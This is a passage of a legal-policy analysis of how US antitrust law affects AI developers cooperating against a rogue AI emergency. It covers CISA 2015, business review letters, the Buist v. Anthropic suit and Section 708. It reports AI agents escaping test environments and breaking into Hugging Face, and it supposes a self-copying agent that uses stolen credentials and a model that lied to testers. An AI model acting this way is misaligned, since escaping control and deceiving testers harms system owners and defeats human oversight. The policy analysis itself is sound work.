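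| What the companies owe | Without registration | With registration |
|---|---|---|
| Proven loss | $100 million | $100 million |
| Extra from tripling | $200 million | None |
| Interest up to the judgment | Usually none | $20 million |
| The customers' lawyers | $10 million | $10 million |
| Total | $310 million | $130 million |

Registration does not change joint liability, so the customers could still collect the whole sum from B alone. It cuts B's worst case from $310 million to $130 million, still a lot to pay for helping a competitor. The companies pay their own lawyers whether or not they register.

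If the companies win, they normally still bear their own legal costs, because the ordinary antitrust rule awards fees only to successful plaintiffs. Under the research act, however, a court can order the losing plaintiff to pay the companies' lawyers if the claim was frivolous, unreasonable, without foundation or in bad faith. This rule covers any joint venture that meets the act's definition, even if its members filed no notice.

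The limit on damages also applies to suits a state brings on behalf of its residents and to private claims under state antitrust laws. A court can still order the companies to end the project. If the customers' loss came from an excluded side agreement, such as one on which customers each company would drop first, the sums in the left-hand column apply instead.

### The 2014 statement on cyber threats

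Companies that defend computer networks once had the same antitrust worries that AI developers have now. The Justice Department and the FTC found in 2014 that some were "hesitant to share cyber threat information with each other, especially competitors", because their lawyers had warned them about antitrust law. In a joint policy statement that April, the agencies said that antitrust should not be "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". They drew on a letter that the Justice Department had sent in 2000 to the Electric Power Research Institute, whose members wanted to warn one another about attacks on energy companies.

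According to an analysis on Mondaq, a legal commentary site, the statement covers technical information such as threat indicators, signatures (patterns that identify a known attack) and defensive measures. It does not cover exchanges about prices, output, costs, customers or strategic plans. Companies don't have to apply to use it, so A could rely on it within minutes of discovering the escape. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, alluded to the statement in September 2026 when he suggested that existing law leaves room for cooperation on safety, so it evidently still reflects the Division's thinking.

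In the emergency, the statement would cover most of step 1 and little else. It binds no one outside the two agencies, and does not strictly bind them either, since officials can withdraw it at any time. According to Mondaq, judges in private and state lawsuits may still find such guidance persuasive, so defendants could cite it.

### The antitrust clause of 2015

Congress gave companies firmer protection 20 months later in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Companies that exchange certain information or help one another for cybersecurity purposes commit no "violation of any provision of antitrust laws", according to the Act's text as quoted by Just Security. They don't need to make a filing, sign a contract or wait for a set period to be protected. The Act also binds private plaintiffs, unlike the agencies' statement. Its definition of "antitrust laws" in the U.S. Code includes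 state antitrust law as far as it is consistent with federal law. A plaintiff might therefore still have an argument under an unusually strict state law, but most states follow the federal rules closely.

Two definitions determine how much companies can share. A "cyber threat indicator" is information "necessary to describe or identify" an item on a list. The version in the U.S. Code (2017) includes these items:

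- "a method of defeating a security control", or a way of exploiting a weakness in a system's security
- a security vulnerability itself, including unusual activity that seems to indicate one
- "malicious cyber command and control", which roughly means a way of accessing or using someone's system remotely without authority
- the harm an incident caused or could cause, including a description of what the intruder took
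- "any other attribute of a cybersecurity threat", if no other law prohibits its disclosure

Title 6 of the U.S. Code currently defines a "defensive measure" as "an action, device, procedure, signature, technique, or other measure" that "detects, prevents, or mitigates a known or suspected cybersecurity threat or security vulnerability". Congress excluded any measure that "destroys, renders unusable, provides unauthorized access to, or substantially harms" a system whose owner has not consented, so the Act does not authorise step 6.

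Congress also listed conduct that the Act does not permit, including fixing prices, dividing markets, boycotting, and exchanging customer lists or "information regarding future competitive planning". Before sharing an indicator, companies must remove personal information that they know has no direct connection to the threat.

### Does a self-copying agent fall within those words?

Just Security argues that the Act does not cover the current risks from AI because it focuses on traditional cybersecurity. This is largely right about distillation, where the copier may only break a provider's terms of service, and about a model that could help someone design a biological weapon. But it understates the Act's coverage of an agent that breaks into computers.

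The Act defines a "cybersecurity threat" as, in essence, an action on or through an information system that may result in an unauthorised effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of that system or the data on it. The definition doesn't require a human attacker, or that the agent's maker meant harm. OpenAI's agents clearly met it when they ran their own code on Hugging Face's servers and downloaded private repositories. A's agent would meet it too, since it escapes from a test environment and uses stolen credentials to run copies of itself on customers' accounts.

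The Act would be much harder to apply to an agent that broke into nothing. Suppose it earned money by doing legitimate work online, opened accounts in an invented name and paid for its servers. The cloud companies hosting it might have a contract claim against somebody, but it would be hard to identify an attack on the security of their systems. Congress expressly excluded actions that solely involve a breach of a consumer's terms of service. However alarmed the companies were, they might have no protection under the Act for sharing information about the agent.

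Once there is a threat, most of what the companies need to do in the first three steps fits the statutory words:

| What the companies share or do | Words that might cover it | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| A reveals which credentials and addresses the agent uses | "command and control"; "any other attribute" of the threat | Covered |
| A explains how the agent got out | "a method of defeating a security control" | Covered |
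| B searches its logs on A's behalf | Assistance with investigating a threat | Covered |
| B lends A an unreleased model or engineers | Assistance with investigating or mitigating a threat | Probably covered |
| C gives A computing time to look for flaws and test repairs | Assistance with mitigating a threat | Probably covered |
| A describes the fault in its training method | "Security vulnerability" | Arguable |
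| A reports that a model lied to its testers but attacked no system | None | Probably not covered |
| All of them refuse to serve a host | Congress listed boycotting as conduct the Act does not permit | Not covered |
| All of them halt a kind of training or release | A halt is neither information nor assistance | Not covered |

The entry on lending matters most because public debate tends to overlook that the 2015 Act's antitrust clause protects assistance as well as information sharing. The statutory text puts no limit on how valuable or technically advanced the assistance may be. B would still have to confine the loan to finding and stopping the agent. Using the borrowed model to improve A's own product would not serve a cybersecurity purpose.

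The fault in the training method is a doubtful case. The Act defines a security vulnerability as any attribute of "hardware, software, process, or procedure" that could help someone defeat a security control. A training method that produces agents inclined to escape from test environments literally fits that definition, because a model is software and training is a process. But one could argue that Congress meant flaws that let intruders into a system, not flaws in how an intruder was made. A court might well prefer this narrower meaning, particularly if rivals had used the exchange to learn about one another's next models. The companies would reduce that risk by describing the fault only in enough detail for others to check their own agents.

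The Act's coverage is also weakest when warnings would do the most good. OpenAI's staff saw agents reaching the internet without permission in May 2026, weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The Act would probably have covered a warning to other developers then, because the agents had already defeated a control. If the first signs had been troubling answers in a test, with no system under attack, OpenAI's lawyers would have had to rely on the ordinary rule of reason.

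### Is the 2015 Act still in force?

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 was in force on December 3, 2026, with eight days left to run. Congress originally gave it ten years, until September 30, 2025, and then let it expire during a government shutdown. According to Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal of CISA 2015* (2025), a spending bill of November 12, 2025 revived it through January 30, 2026. It lapsed again for a few days before a law signed on February 3 extended it through September 30. *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) reports that this extension applied retroactively from the original expiry date. Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* confirms that Congress changed only the expiry date.

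The most recent extension is part of another stopgap spending law, which President Trump signed on September 2 and which funds the government through December 11 (IBTimes UK, *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline*). As of December 3, Congress had not agreed on a successor (The Rio Times, *Outgoing US Congress Faces Dec. 11 Shutdown*, 2026). CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* described a further stopgap as all but inevitable, but that law would also have to extend the Act.

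A long-term renewal of the cyber information-sharing law has been stuck in the Senate for more than a year. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, insists that any long renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). The House has put a renewal through 2035 into its annual defence bill. According to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*, the same section would add a definition of AI to the Act. The House text also covers the use of AI for cybersecurity, but MeriTalk's article does not mention joint refusals or joint halts.

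A lapse in the Act matters less for past conduct than for decisions made during the lapse. The Act has always provided that earlier sharing stays protected after it expires, and Congress later filled the 2025 gap. But a lawyer advising A in October 2025 could not have known that Congress would do so. B's lawyer would face the same uncertainty if A's agent escaped on December 12, 2026 and Congress had let the Act lapse again.

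The government also depends on the Act. The Treasury Department runs a new AI cybersecurity clearinghouse called Gold Eagle, through which companies and government agencies are supposed to find and patch software flaws quickly. Industry associations told House leaders that the project would be "fundamentally at risk" without the Act's protections, in a letter quoted in Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026).

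### Asking the agencies in advance

Companies can also ask officials about a specific plan. The Justice Department's Antitrust Division answers with a business review letter stating whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. The FTC issues advisory opinions, sometimes from the Commission itself but more often from its staff. Companies submit a written description and supporting documents to either agency, which publishes its answer. Just Security reports that the process often takes months. The Justice Department moved much faster during the pandemic, but no one can be sure it would do so again.

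Neither procedure produces a ruling on the law. The Justice Department reserves the right to sue later if it thinks the public interest requires it. The Commission can rescind its opinion, although it will not then proceed against a company that gave it the full facts, relied on the opinion in good faith and stopped promptly when told to. A staff opinion does not bind the Commission. No letter or opinion binds a state or a customer, and a plaintiff's lawyer might find the published request useful because it explains how the companies meant to cooperate.

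Both procedures also cover only proposed conduct, which is a problem in a live emergency. If A, B and C began working together on Monday, they could not ask on Tuesday for approval of what they had already done. If they waited for an answer before starting, they would act too late.

The procedures are more useful before an emergency. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, for example, could write an emergency plan that specifies which data they would exchange, which employees would see it, how a loan of a model would work and when these arrangements would end. They could then request a letter. The plan would have to be concrete because the agencies don't answer hypothetical questions, but a signed plan with named participants and a clear trigger is hardly hypothetical. Unlike the two statutes, a letter could in principle cover any of the first five steps, including a joint refusal or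 a short halt. The Justice Department would presumably agree more readily to the exchange of warnings than to a halt.

Woodward has at least invited such requests, saying in September that anyone at a frontier developer with a concern "would get a meeting". One of the Chamber of Commerce's specialists stressed that replies should be prompt. Another said a business review letter was well suited to the problem, but wished for more confidence in today's agencies.

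### The guidelines that nobody has replaced

Until December 2024, the *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors*, which the two agencies issued in 2000, gave lawyers general guidance. It explained how officials analysed joint projects and described two "safety zones". The agencies would normally leave a collaboration alone if its members had no more than 20 per cent of the market between them. They would do the same for joint research if at least three other independent research efforts could compete with it. Neither zone covered agreements that are unlawful per se.

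These zones would have been of limited use to A, B and C. Three leading frontier developers would probably together hold more than 20 per cent of any market a plaintiff would want to define. Each company that joined the defence would also have made it less likely that three comparable rivals remained outside, and so less likely that the project was protected. The guidelines were still useful because they showed in-house lawyers how officials would think about a case. The 2014 statement on cyber threats also relied on them for its reasoning.

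The agencies withdrew the guidelines without replacing them. They opened a public consultation on new ones in February 2026, and RAND, the Council on Strategic Risks and several other research groups asked for guidance on AI safety or security. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) described the revision as still under way in July. In September the Justice Department was reportedly considering new guidance that would cover AI safety. No replacement appears to have come out by early December.

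New guidelines might also permit less than companies hope. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, said of proposals for an AI exemption that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that large companies would use it to keep smaller ones out. Officials who share this view might readily extend the 2014 statement from cyber threats to dangerous behaviour in AI models, which would help with the early warnings that the 2015 Act misses. They might be less willing to approve agreements on the pace of development. According to Mondaq's analysis, discussions of release timing, training investment and model capabilities come much closer to breaking antitrust law, because they concern output and strategy.

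Even if the agencies issued generous guidelines, customers and state attorneys general could still sue over a joint refusal or a joint halt, the two steps for which the companies most need protection. Only Congress can limit what such plaintiffs may claim, as it did for joint research in 1984 and for cyber threats in 2015.

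## Has antitrust law in practice kept AI companies from cooperating?

AI companies have said for years that antitrust law keeps them from working together on safety, yet in that time they have founded a joint association, tested one another's models and exchanged data about people who copy their products. Their statements may be unreliable, because a company that wants legal protection has a reason to exaggerate its fear of the law, and one that expects a lawsuit has a reason to deny that it ever needed permission. Their actions are better evidence, and they vary considerably by type of cooperation.

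### What the Frontier Model Forum does and avoids

Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. Chris Meserole told a House subcommittee on June 4, 2026, that all six of the Forum's current members had joined a voluntary agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in the most advanced models (*Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*). The agreement covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers as well as cyberattacks. So the companies already have a private channel for exchanging warning signs, the first of the six steps.

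By April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were also exchanging information through the Forum to detect distillation, in which customers copy their models, according to a Bloomberg report carried in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. OpenAI confirmed that it took part. Unnamed people familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the exchange remained limited because the companies were unsure what antitrust guidance allowed.

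According to Just Security, Meserole testified that members had taken "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even in discussing how to identify distillation, and that they "have not had a conversation about how to counter it".

This is the best evidence that antitrust law has changed what the companies do. The members compare accounts and patterns of use to identify distillers, but they stopped at about the point where the legal risk rises. Countering a distiller might require them to close the same accounts or agree to limit who gets a new model, which lawyers would recognise as a possible group boycott and a possible output restraint. Rivalry would not explain this very well, because comparing accounts exposes more of their business to one another than those measures would. All of them would also gain from countering distillation, which American officials have estimated costs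 the companies billions of dollars in profit each year, according to a person Bloomberg interviewed.

Meserole works for the Forum, an association funded by companies that would benefit from an exemption. However, the Forum has a policy against lobbying, and he told the subcommittee that he would not argue for specific measures. He did ask for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control rules, and on when information they volunteer to the government might become public.

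### What in-house lawyers allow

In 2024 the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, predicted that without guidance or a safe harbour, cautious company lawyers were "unlikely to allow any significant cooperation or communication between rank and file employees". Events have only partly confirmed this, since companies have cooperated through formal channels that their lawyers could supervise. Just Security nevertheless quotes the prediction as if it had been confirmed.

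Antitrust law may well have discouraged informal contact between AI companies. Just Security reports that the law is too unclear for in-house lawyers to let researchers approach their counterparts at other companies directly, and that employees at off-the-record meetings often name their lawyers' concerns as a central reason for the lack of cooperation. Outsiders cannot check these accounts, and blaming lawyers is a convenient way to avoid discussing whether the companies trust each other. But the explanation is plausible, because a researcher who notices something strange in a model and isn't sure it matters will rarely spend days with a lawyer in order to ask a friend at a rival company whether they have seen it too.

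The Forum's channel works for a threat that somebody has already recognised. It is less useful when two people would need to combine odd observations before either recognised a threat, which is how an early warning about a rogue system would often begin.

The companies' requests for guidance are weaker evidence, because asking takes little effort and any company would like more legal certainty. Anthropic has said that clarity on antitrust "would help determine whether and how AI labs can collaborate on safety standards", and Just Security cites similar appeals by OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A company with serious antitrust concerns about a specific project could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter. Felstead in March 2026 and Mondaq after the events of September both described this as an option, not as something the companies had done.

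### Testing and lending models

When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only public ones. Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may be the reason, but he cites no one at either company.

Commercial secrecy explains equally well why developers would keep rivals away from unreleased models, since an unreleased model is probably a developer's most valuable secret. The Commerce Department's testing institute has completed more than 40 evaluations of frontier models, many of them before release, according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*. Those evaluations don't show whether secrecy or antitrust law is the obstacle, because a government laboratory is not a competitor, so giving it access risks neither losing customers to it nor being accused of colluding with it.

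Project Glasswing is better evidence that companies will share a restricted model if they want to. In 2026 Anthropic judged its Mythos model too good at finding software flaws for general release and gave a preview version to selected partners, who use it to find and repair flaws in important software. The partners also exchange technical information and good practice. Andy Ogles, the chairman of the subcommittee that heard Meserole, evidently meant Mythos when he mentioned a model shared with "roughly 50 large companies" (transcript in Hendrix 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*). OpenAI has a comparable programme for defenders, Trusted Access for Cyber, and at the government's request it first released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners.

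Anthropic went ahead with Glasswing despite some legal risk. According to AI Central, an April analysis in ProMarket, a competition policy publication, argued that Glasswing could breach Section 1 of the Sherman Act, because its members get exclusive use of a model far ahead of any sold to the public, and AI companies have a record of overstating dangers to justify withholding models. The natural plaintiff would be a software company that was left out of the group and competes with its members. In June, Meserole nevertheless cited Glasswing to Congress as a good example of helping defenders.

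Glasswing is still only a partial precedent for step 2, in which developer B lends a model to its rival A. Anthropic supplies Mythos on its own terms and to users of its choosing, which is legally safer. Glasswing also gave Anthropic publicity and goodwill from some large customers. B would get little of either from rescuing A, and would reveal its next product to A's engineers.

### Rivalry and secrecy

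AI companies would still not communicate fully if Congress repealed the Sherman Act. The clearest sign is that SpaceXAI is not a member of the Forum. The same antitrust law governs SpaceXAI and the six members, so it does not explain why SpaceXAI has not joined. Elon Musk, who controls SpaceXAI, helped to found OpenAI and later sued it.

The members, by contrast, have financial ties. Microsoft owns about 27 per cent of OpenAI, according to AI Central, and Amazon holds a large stake in Anthropic. These stakes give some members a direct interest in one another's safety, but they would also make a judge more suspicious of any agreement to compete less.

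Developers keep some information secret even from people who are not competitors. OpenAI limited what METR and Redwood Research could publish about the Hugging Face attack, for reasons unrelated to antitrust law.

Whether the companies cooperate depends heavily on their own interests. Distillation hurts each of them commercially, and they found a lawful way to share information about it even while complaining that the law was unclear. A developer gains much less by telling rivals that its own agent has misbehaved, since the news may reach customers, regulators and the press. An antitrust exemption would remove one reason for keeping quiet about such an incident, but the developer would still risk embarrassment.

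### The talks of 2026 and the view of officials

On September 15, 2026, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said that OpenAI had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks and did not think the companies needed an antitrust waiver to do so. Asianet Newsable, summarising a Bloomberg report, said the talks seemed to concern cooperation on safety, not a general agreement to slow down. A day earlier, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that his company need not wait for an exemption or a new law. On September 12, Dario Amodei of Anthropic had called on the government to issue a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations.

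These positions conflict less than they appear to, because people were using the word "safety" for different activities. In October AI companies were asking Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow development together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. A company can consistently believe that it needs permission to agree to a slowdown but not to talk about safety. The parts of American antitrust law described above support both beliefs.

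The timing suggests that antitrust law does discourage AI companies from cooperating, but not very strongly. Between Meserole's testimony in June and Lehane's statement in September, Congress passed no exemption and the agencies issued no new guidelines. But in that time OpenAI's agents broke into another company, and three rivals then talked for weeks about safety under the same law that had supposedly made them careful in the spring. Nobody has published what they discussed, so they may have kept to the legally safest subjects.

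Current and former antitrust officials have mostly told the companies that they worry too much. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's Antitrust Division under President Biden, agreed with Woodward, its current head, that existing law leaves room for cooperation on safety. Kanter said legitimate work on safety and security needs no exemption "because the antitrust laws don't prohibit that kind of work". Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, argued that existing law was enough to deal with dangerous or untested products. Even before the dispute, Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, had warned enforcers to be wary of intervening in AI, which he described as a competitive market (Bloomberg Law, *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says*, 2026).

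Agreement between a Biden appointee and a Trump appointee gives the companies some reassurance, but Kanter's statement was narrow. He also said that AI companies "do not need to coordinate in order to deliver safe and secure products". According to Mondaq, he was separating the exchange of threat information, which he considers lawful, from an exemption that could shelter a cartel. His reassurance therefore covered warnings and perhaps joint testing, which the companies were already doing, but not a joint halt. Khan and Kanter have also left office, and their opinions are not binding.

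### *Buist v. Anthropic*

On September 18, 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed *Buist v. Anthropic PBC* in the federal court for the Northern District of California. They sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, and proposed to represent all U.S. paying subscribers to those services. According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, they claim that the four companies broke Section 1 by agreeing to improve competing products more slowly. The plaintiffs want triple damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

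The plaintiffs rely on public statements and cite no internal documents or confidential witnesses. On September 12 Amodei published his essay calling on the industry to "pace the frontier". Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded in agreement the same day, according to Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The plaintiffs treat the essay as an offer and the responses as acceptance. They write that the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They also allege that the coordination began earlier, and point to a July statement, signed by senior employees of several developers, about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

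The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own for safety, according to Hindustan Times' *'Violates antitrust laws'*. They also don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). But they argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", in a passage quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

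That argument is close to the Supreme Court's reasoning in the 1978 engineers' case, and it is the strongest part of the suit. It lets the plaintiffs avoid arguing about whether AI is dangerous. Stan notes that they don't allege the safety concerns are fake, and under the engineers' case they don't need to.

Their weakest point is proving an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) the Supreme Court required plaintiffs to state facts that make an agreement plausible, and held that parallel behaviour is not enough when each company could have had its own reasons for it. Praise for an essay is not clearly a promise to do anything. Nobody said which models would be delayed, for how long, or what would happen to a company that did not go along. Altman specifically backed Amodei's proposal to let independent evaluators work inside the companies, and they could do that without delaying any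 product.

The plaintiffs have a useful precedent in *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939). A manager of two Texas cinema chains sent the same letter to eight film distributors, demanding among other things that they set a minimum ticket price for later showings of their films. Each distributor could see from the letter that the other seven had received it. The Supreme Court upheld a finding that they had conspired, although there was no direct evidence that they had spoken to one another, because each knew that the plan needed all of them and went along with it. An essay that the whole industry reads resembles that letter. But the distributors then imposed the restrictions, and it is much harder to show that AI developers slowed down. In November Anthropic was still developing more advanced systems and preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could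 force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*.

Even a real slowdown would be hard to attribute to a pact. OpenAI paused training twice in 2026 after its own agents escaped their test environments, and those escapes were reason enough to pause without an agreement with other companies. The customers would also have to show how much better their subscriptions would have been without the pact.

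The court has so far dealt with preliminary matters. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and move the dispute to private arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed on October 27 (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported on November 16 that the judge had refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself. That decision did not address whether the companies had agreed to anything.

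### What a private suit can do when officials are content

Four subscribers brought a case against safety cooperation, though federal officials had shown no interest in bringing one. Even if it fails, lawyers advising AI companies can no longer treat private suits as a remote possibility.

Even a weak suit matters because the potential damages are large. In an invented example, the four services have 20 million paying subscribers between them, and a jury finds that each subscriber lost one dollar a month for a year. The court triples the $240 million loss to $720 million, and the plaintiffs may collect all of that from any one of the four companies. A general counsel who sees a 2 per cent chance of that outcome would put the expected cost at about $14 million before legal fees.

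The plaintiffs have also used the companies' caution as evidence against them. According to Stan, they present Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and the decision to go ahead without one as proof of intent. They use Lehane's confirmation of the three-company talks as part of the same argument. A judge may well reject this, because a person can ask whether something is lawful without believing that it isn't. But the tactic will lead company lawyers to advise executives to say less about cooperation in public and put less in writing. That is bad for a joint defence, which depends on companies explaining clearly what they are doing and why.

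A lawsuit over an alleged agreement to slow AI development can discourage companies from exchanging warnings. If the case goes forward, the plaintiffs will probably demand records of the companies' safety talks to look for a promise to delay. Lawful conversations would then become evidence in a dispute about something else.

On November 12, four nonprofit groups, including Public Citizen and the Alliance for Secure AI, asked a state court in San Francisco to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI from developing or releasing new models. They rely on California's unfair competition law and allege that the companies endanger public health and interfere with people's use of their property, including their computers. The companies could therefore be sued both for agreeing to slow down and for failing to. Obeying a court order, like obeying a statute, would raise no antitrust problem.

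### Which of the six steps the law has deterred

Antitrust law has not prevented companies from exchanging warning signs (step 1), but it has made the exchange slower and more formal. It has probably also discouraged engineers from comparing notes before anyone is sure there is a threat. Companies outside the Forum have no channel for this exchange, though antitrust law is a poor explanation for SpaceXAI's lack of one.

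For step 2, lending a model, the evidence is mixed. Glasswing shows that a developer will share a restricted model with defenders despite some antitrust risk. There is no public example of a developer lending an unreleased model to a direct rival, but commercial secrecy explains that at least as well as the law does. There is no evidence on step 3, because no rivals are known to have pooled compute against a threat, or to have dropped a plan to do so on legal advice. OpenAI gave computing credits to METR and Redwood Research, but they received them as investigators, not competitors.

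The deterrent effect is clearest for step 4, a joint refusal to serve someone. The Forum's members would not discuss countermeasures against distillation, although they were losing money to it. Meserole did not list the countermeasures they avoided discussing, but cutting off the same accounts is the obvious one. The companies have instead acted separately, as when Anthropic barred Chinese-controlled companies from using Claude in 2025.

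Antitrust law also deters step 5, a joint halt, and since September the companies have been able to cite a lawsuit. Apart from the legal risk, each developer fears losing ground to the others. An exemption would let them agree to halt, but it would not give them a reason to trust each other to do so. None of these disputes has involved step 6, entering other people's machines.

Almost all of this evidence comes from ordinary business, where a lawyer's refusal does the company little harm. In an emergency, the same lawyer would have to weigh a possible lawsuit in a few years against immediate damage, and might well approve the first three steps within hours. Steps 4 and 5 would be harder to approve even then, because the companies have never discussed them in enough detail to know what they would be agreeing to.

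## How have other industries been allowed to cooperate in an emergency?

US governments have let competitors work together against a pandemic, an oil shortage and a computer bug, almost always with a different legal tool. The 1984 research act and the 2015 cyber law protect cooperation that companies organise themselves. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act protects only cooperation that the government starts and supervises, but it can cover much more, possibly including a joint halt.

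### How Section 708 works

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, at the start of the Korean War, to let the president direct industry towards military needs. It has since widened the term "national defense" to include natural disasters, terrorist attacks and other emergencies (Neenan and Nicastro 2023, *The Defense Production Act of 1950*). Under Section 708, competitors can sign a "voluntary agreement", a government-sponsored joint plan that gives them a defence against antitrust claims. The FTC gives the example of an agreement to make ships and port facilities available to the military.

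The U.S. Code sets out the procedure:

1. The president finds that there may be a direct threat to the national defence or to the programmes that prepare for it.
2. The president can delegate the work to a Senate-confirmed official, the sponsor. The sponsor must consult the Attorney General and the FTC at least ten days before approaching any company, and needs the Attorney General's approval to begin.
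3. The sponsor announces a meeting in the Federal Register at least seven days ahead and chairs it. Officials from the Justice Department and the FTC take part, and someone keeps a verbatim transcript. The public may attend unless the sponsor closes the meeting, for instance to protect trade secrets or classified information.
4. The companies write down what they will do. They can put the details in separate "plans of action" and add more of these later.
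5. The sponsor certifies that the agreement is necessary and sends a copy to Congress. The Attorney General must find in writing that no less anticompetitive arrangement could reasonably achieve the purpose. The agreement then takes effect for five years, and officials can renew it.
6. The companies keep records of their cooperation and open them to officials. A federal employee attends their meetings. The sponsor or the Attorney General can end the agreement at any time, and the protection stops immediately for anything the companies do afterwards.

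The defence applies to civil and criminal cases under federal antitrust law and similar state laws, so it covers suits by customers and state attorneys general, whom a business review letter cannot bind. But the company has to prove that its actions fell within the approved agreement and that officials authorised and actively supervised the cooperation. It loses the defence if the plaintiff shows that it acted for the purpose of violating antitrust law.

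Talks to draft an agreement are protected separately if the president initiated the agreement and the companies followed the rules for meetings. A, B and C would not be protected if they called one another and drafted a plan on their own.

### Medical supplies in the pandemic

In early 2020, American hospitals ran short of masks, gowns and ventilators. On March 27, President Trump gave the health and homeland security secretaries the power to use Section 708 against COVID-19. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) held a public meeting in May to develop an agreement, which took effect 143 days after Trump delegated the power, on August 17. The first plan of action, for protective equipment, followed in December. Later plans covered tests, drugs, medical devices and medical gases.

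Manufacturers and distributors could discuss shortages and coordinate who would make what and where to send it. They had no protection for anything outside the agreement and its plans. Much of the commercially sensitive data went to FEMA so that rivals would not see it directly. FEMA ran the meetings and the antitrust agencies monitored them. By law the agreement lasted until August 2025 unless officials renewed it.

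The Section 708 agreement took effect after the worst of the spring shortage had passed. It gave the industry a good framework for a long pandemic but did not help in the first weeks, when companies relied on letters from the Justice Department.

The government has not become noticeably faster since. In June 2026 Trump invoked Section 708 for makers of missiles and other munitions, after the war with Iran had drawn down American stocks. Michael Cadenazzi, the Pentagon official in charge, had been working towards an agreement since about September 2025, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*, and Defense Daily's *Trump Leverages Defense Production Act To Boost Munitions Collaboration Within Industry* also reported that the effort had taken nine months. Even then, the president had only made the finding and delegated the work to his defence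 secretary, as Edwards (2026) describes in *Michael Cadenazzi*. The companies still had to write the agreement. Officials did not have a deadline of days, so nine months is a poor guide to how fast they could move in a crisis, but it does suggest that the procedure involves a lot of work.

### Is it in force, and could a president use it for AI?

Section 708 is in force in 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists it among the few provisions of the Act that have no expiry date. Most other provisions were due to lapse on September 30, 2026, but a stopgap spending law in early September extended the government's defence production powers, according to The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026). The administration was still using the Act in October to raise fuel production (CBS News' *Trump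 to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* (2026)).

If Congress let the rest of the Act lapse, Section 708 would survive, but the Act's definitions, including that of "national defense", would expire, according to the U.S. Code's *Termination of chapter*. A judge would probably still use the old definition, but a plaintiff could argue that it no longer applies.

The definition suits a serious AI emergency fairly well. It covers protecting and restoring critical infrastructure, which under the Act includes computer-based systems whose loss would badly damage the country's security, economy or public health. An agent running copies of itself at several large cloud companies could plausibly threaten such systems. The president only has to find that conditions "may" pose a direct threat, though that finding would be harder to defend for an incident as limited as the attack on Hugging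 Face.

Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI relied on the Act for rules on testing and reporting, as the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, pointed out. The rules used the government's power to demand information from industry, not Section 708, and Trump revoked the order in January 2025. *The Defence production act and AI policy* (NathanBarnard, 2024) suggested using Section 708 to protect an agreement among AI companies to pause when a model failed a safety test.

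Critics think presidents have already stretched the Act too far. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that administrations of both parties have used an ever wider definition of national defence to subsidise favoured industries. But Congress seems comfortable with a wide definition. A bill to renew the Act until 2031 would put more emphasis on public health emergencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The bill passed its House committee by 41 votes to none in April.

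### The Justice Department's letters of 2020

The Justice Department often takes months to issue an ordinary business review letter. On March 24, 2020, the department and the FTC promised to answer questions about COVID-19 projects within seven days of receiving the necessary information. Eleven days later the Justice Department sent a letter to five large distributors of medical supplies: McKesson, Cardinal Health, Owens & Minor, Medline and Henry Schein. The companies wanted to work with one another and the government to find protective equipment, much of it overseas, and get it to where it was most needed.

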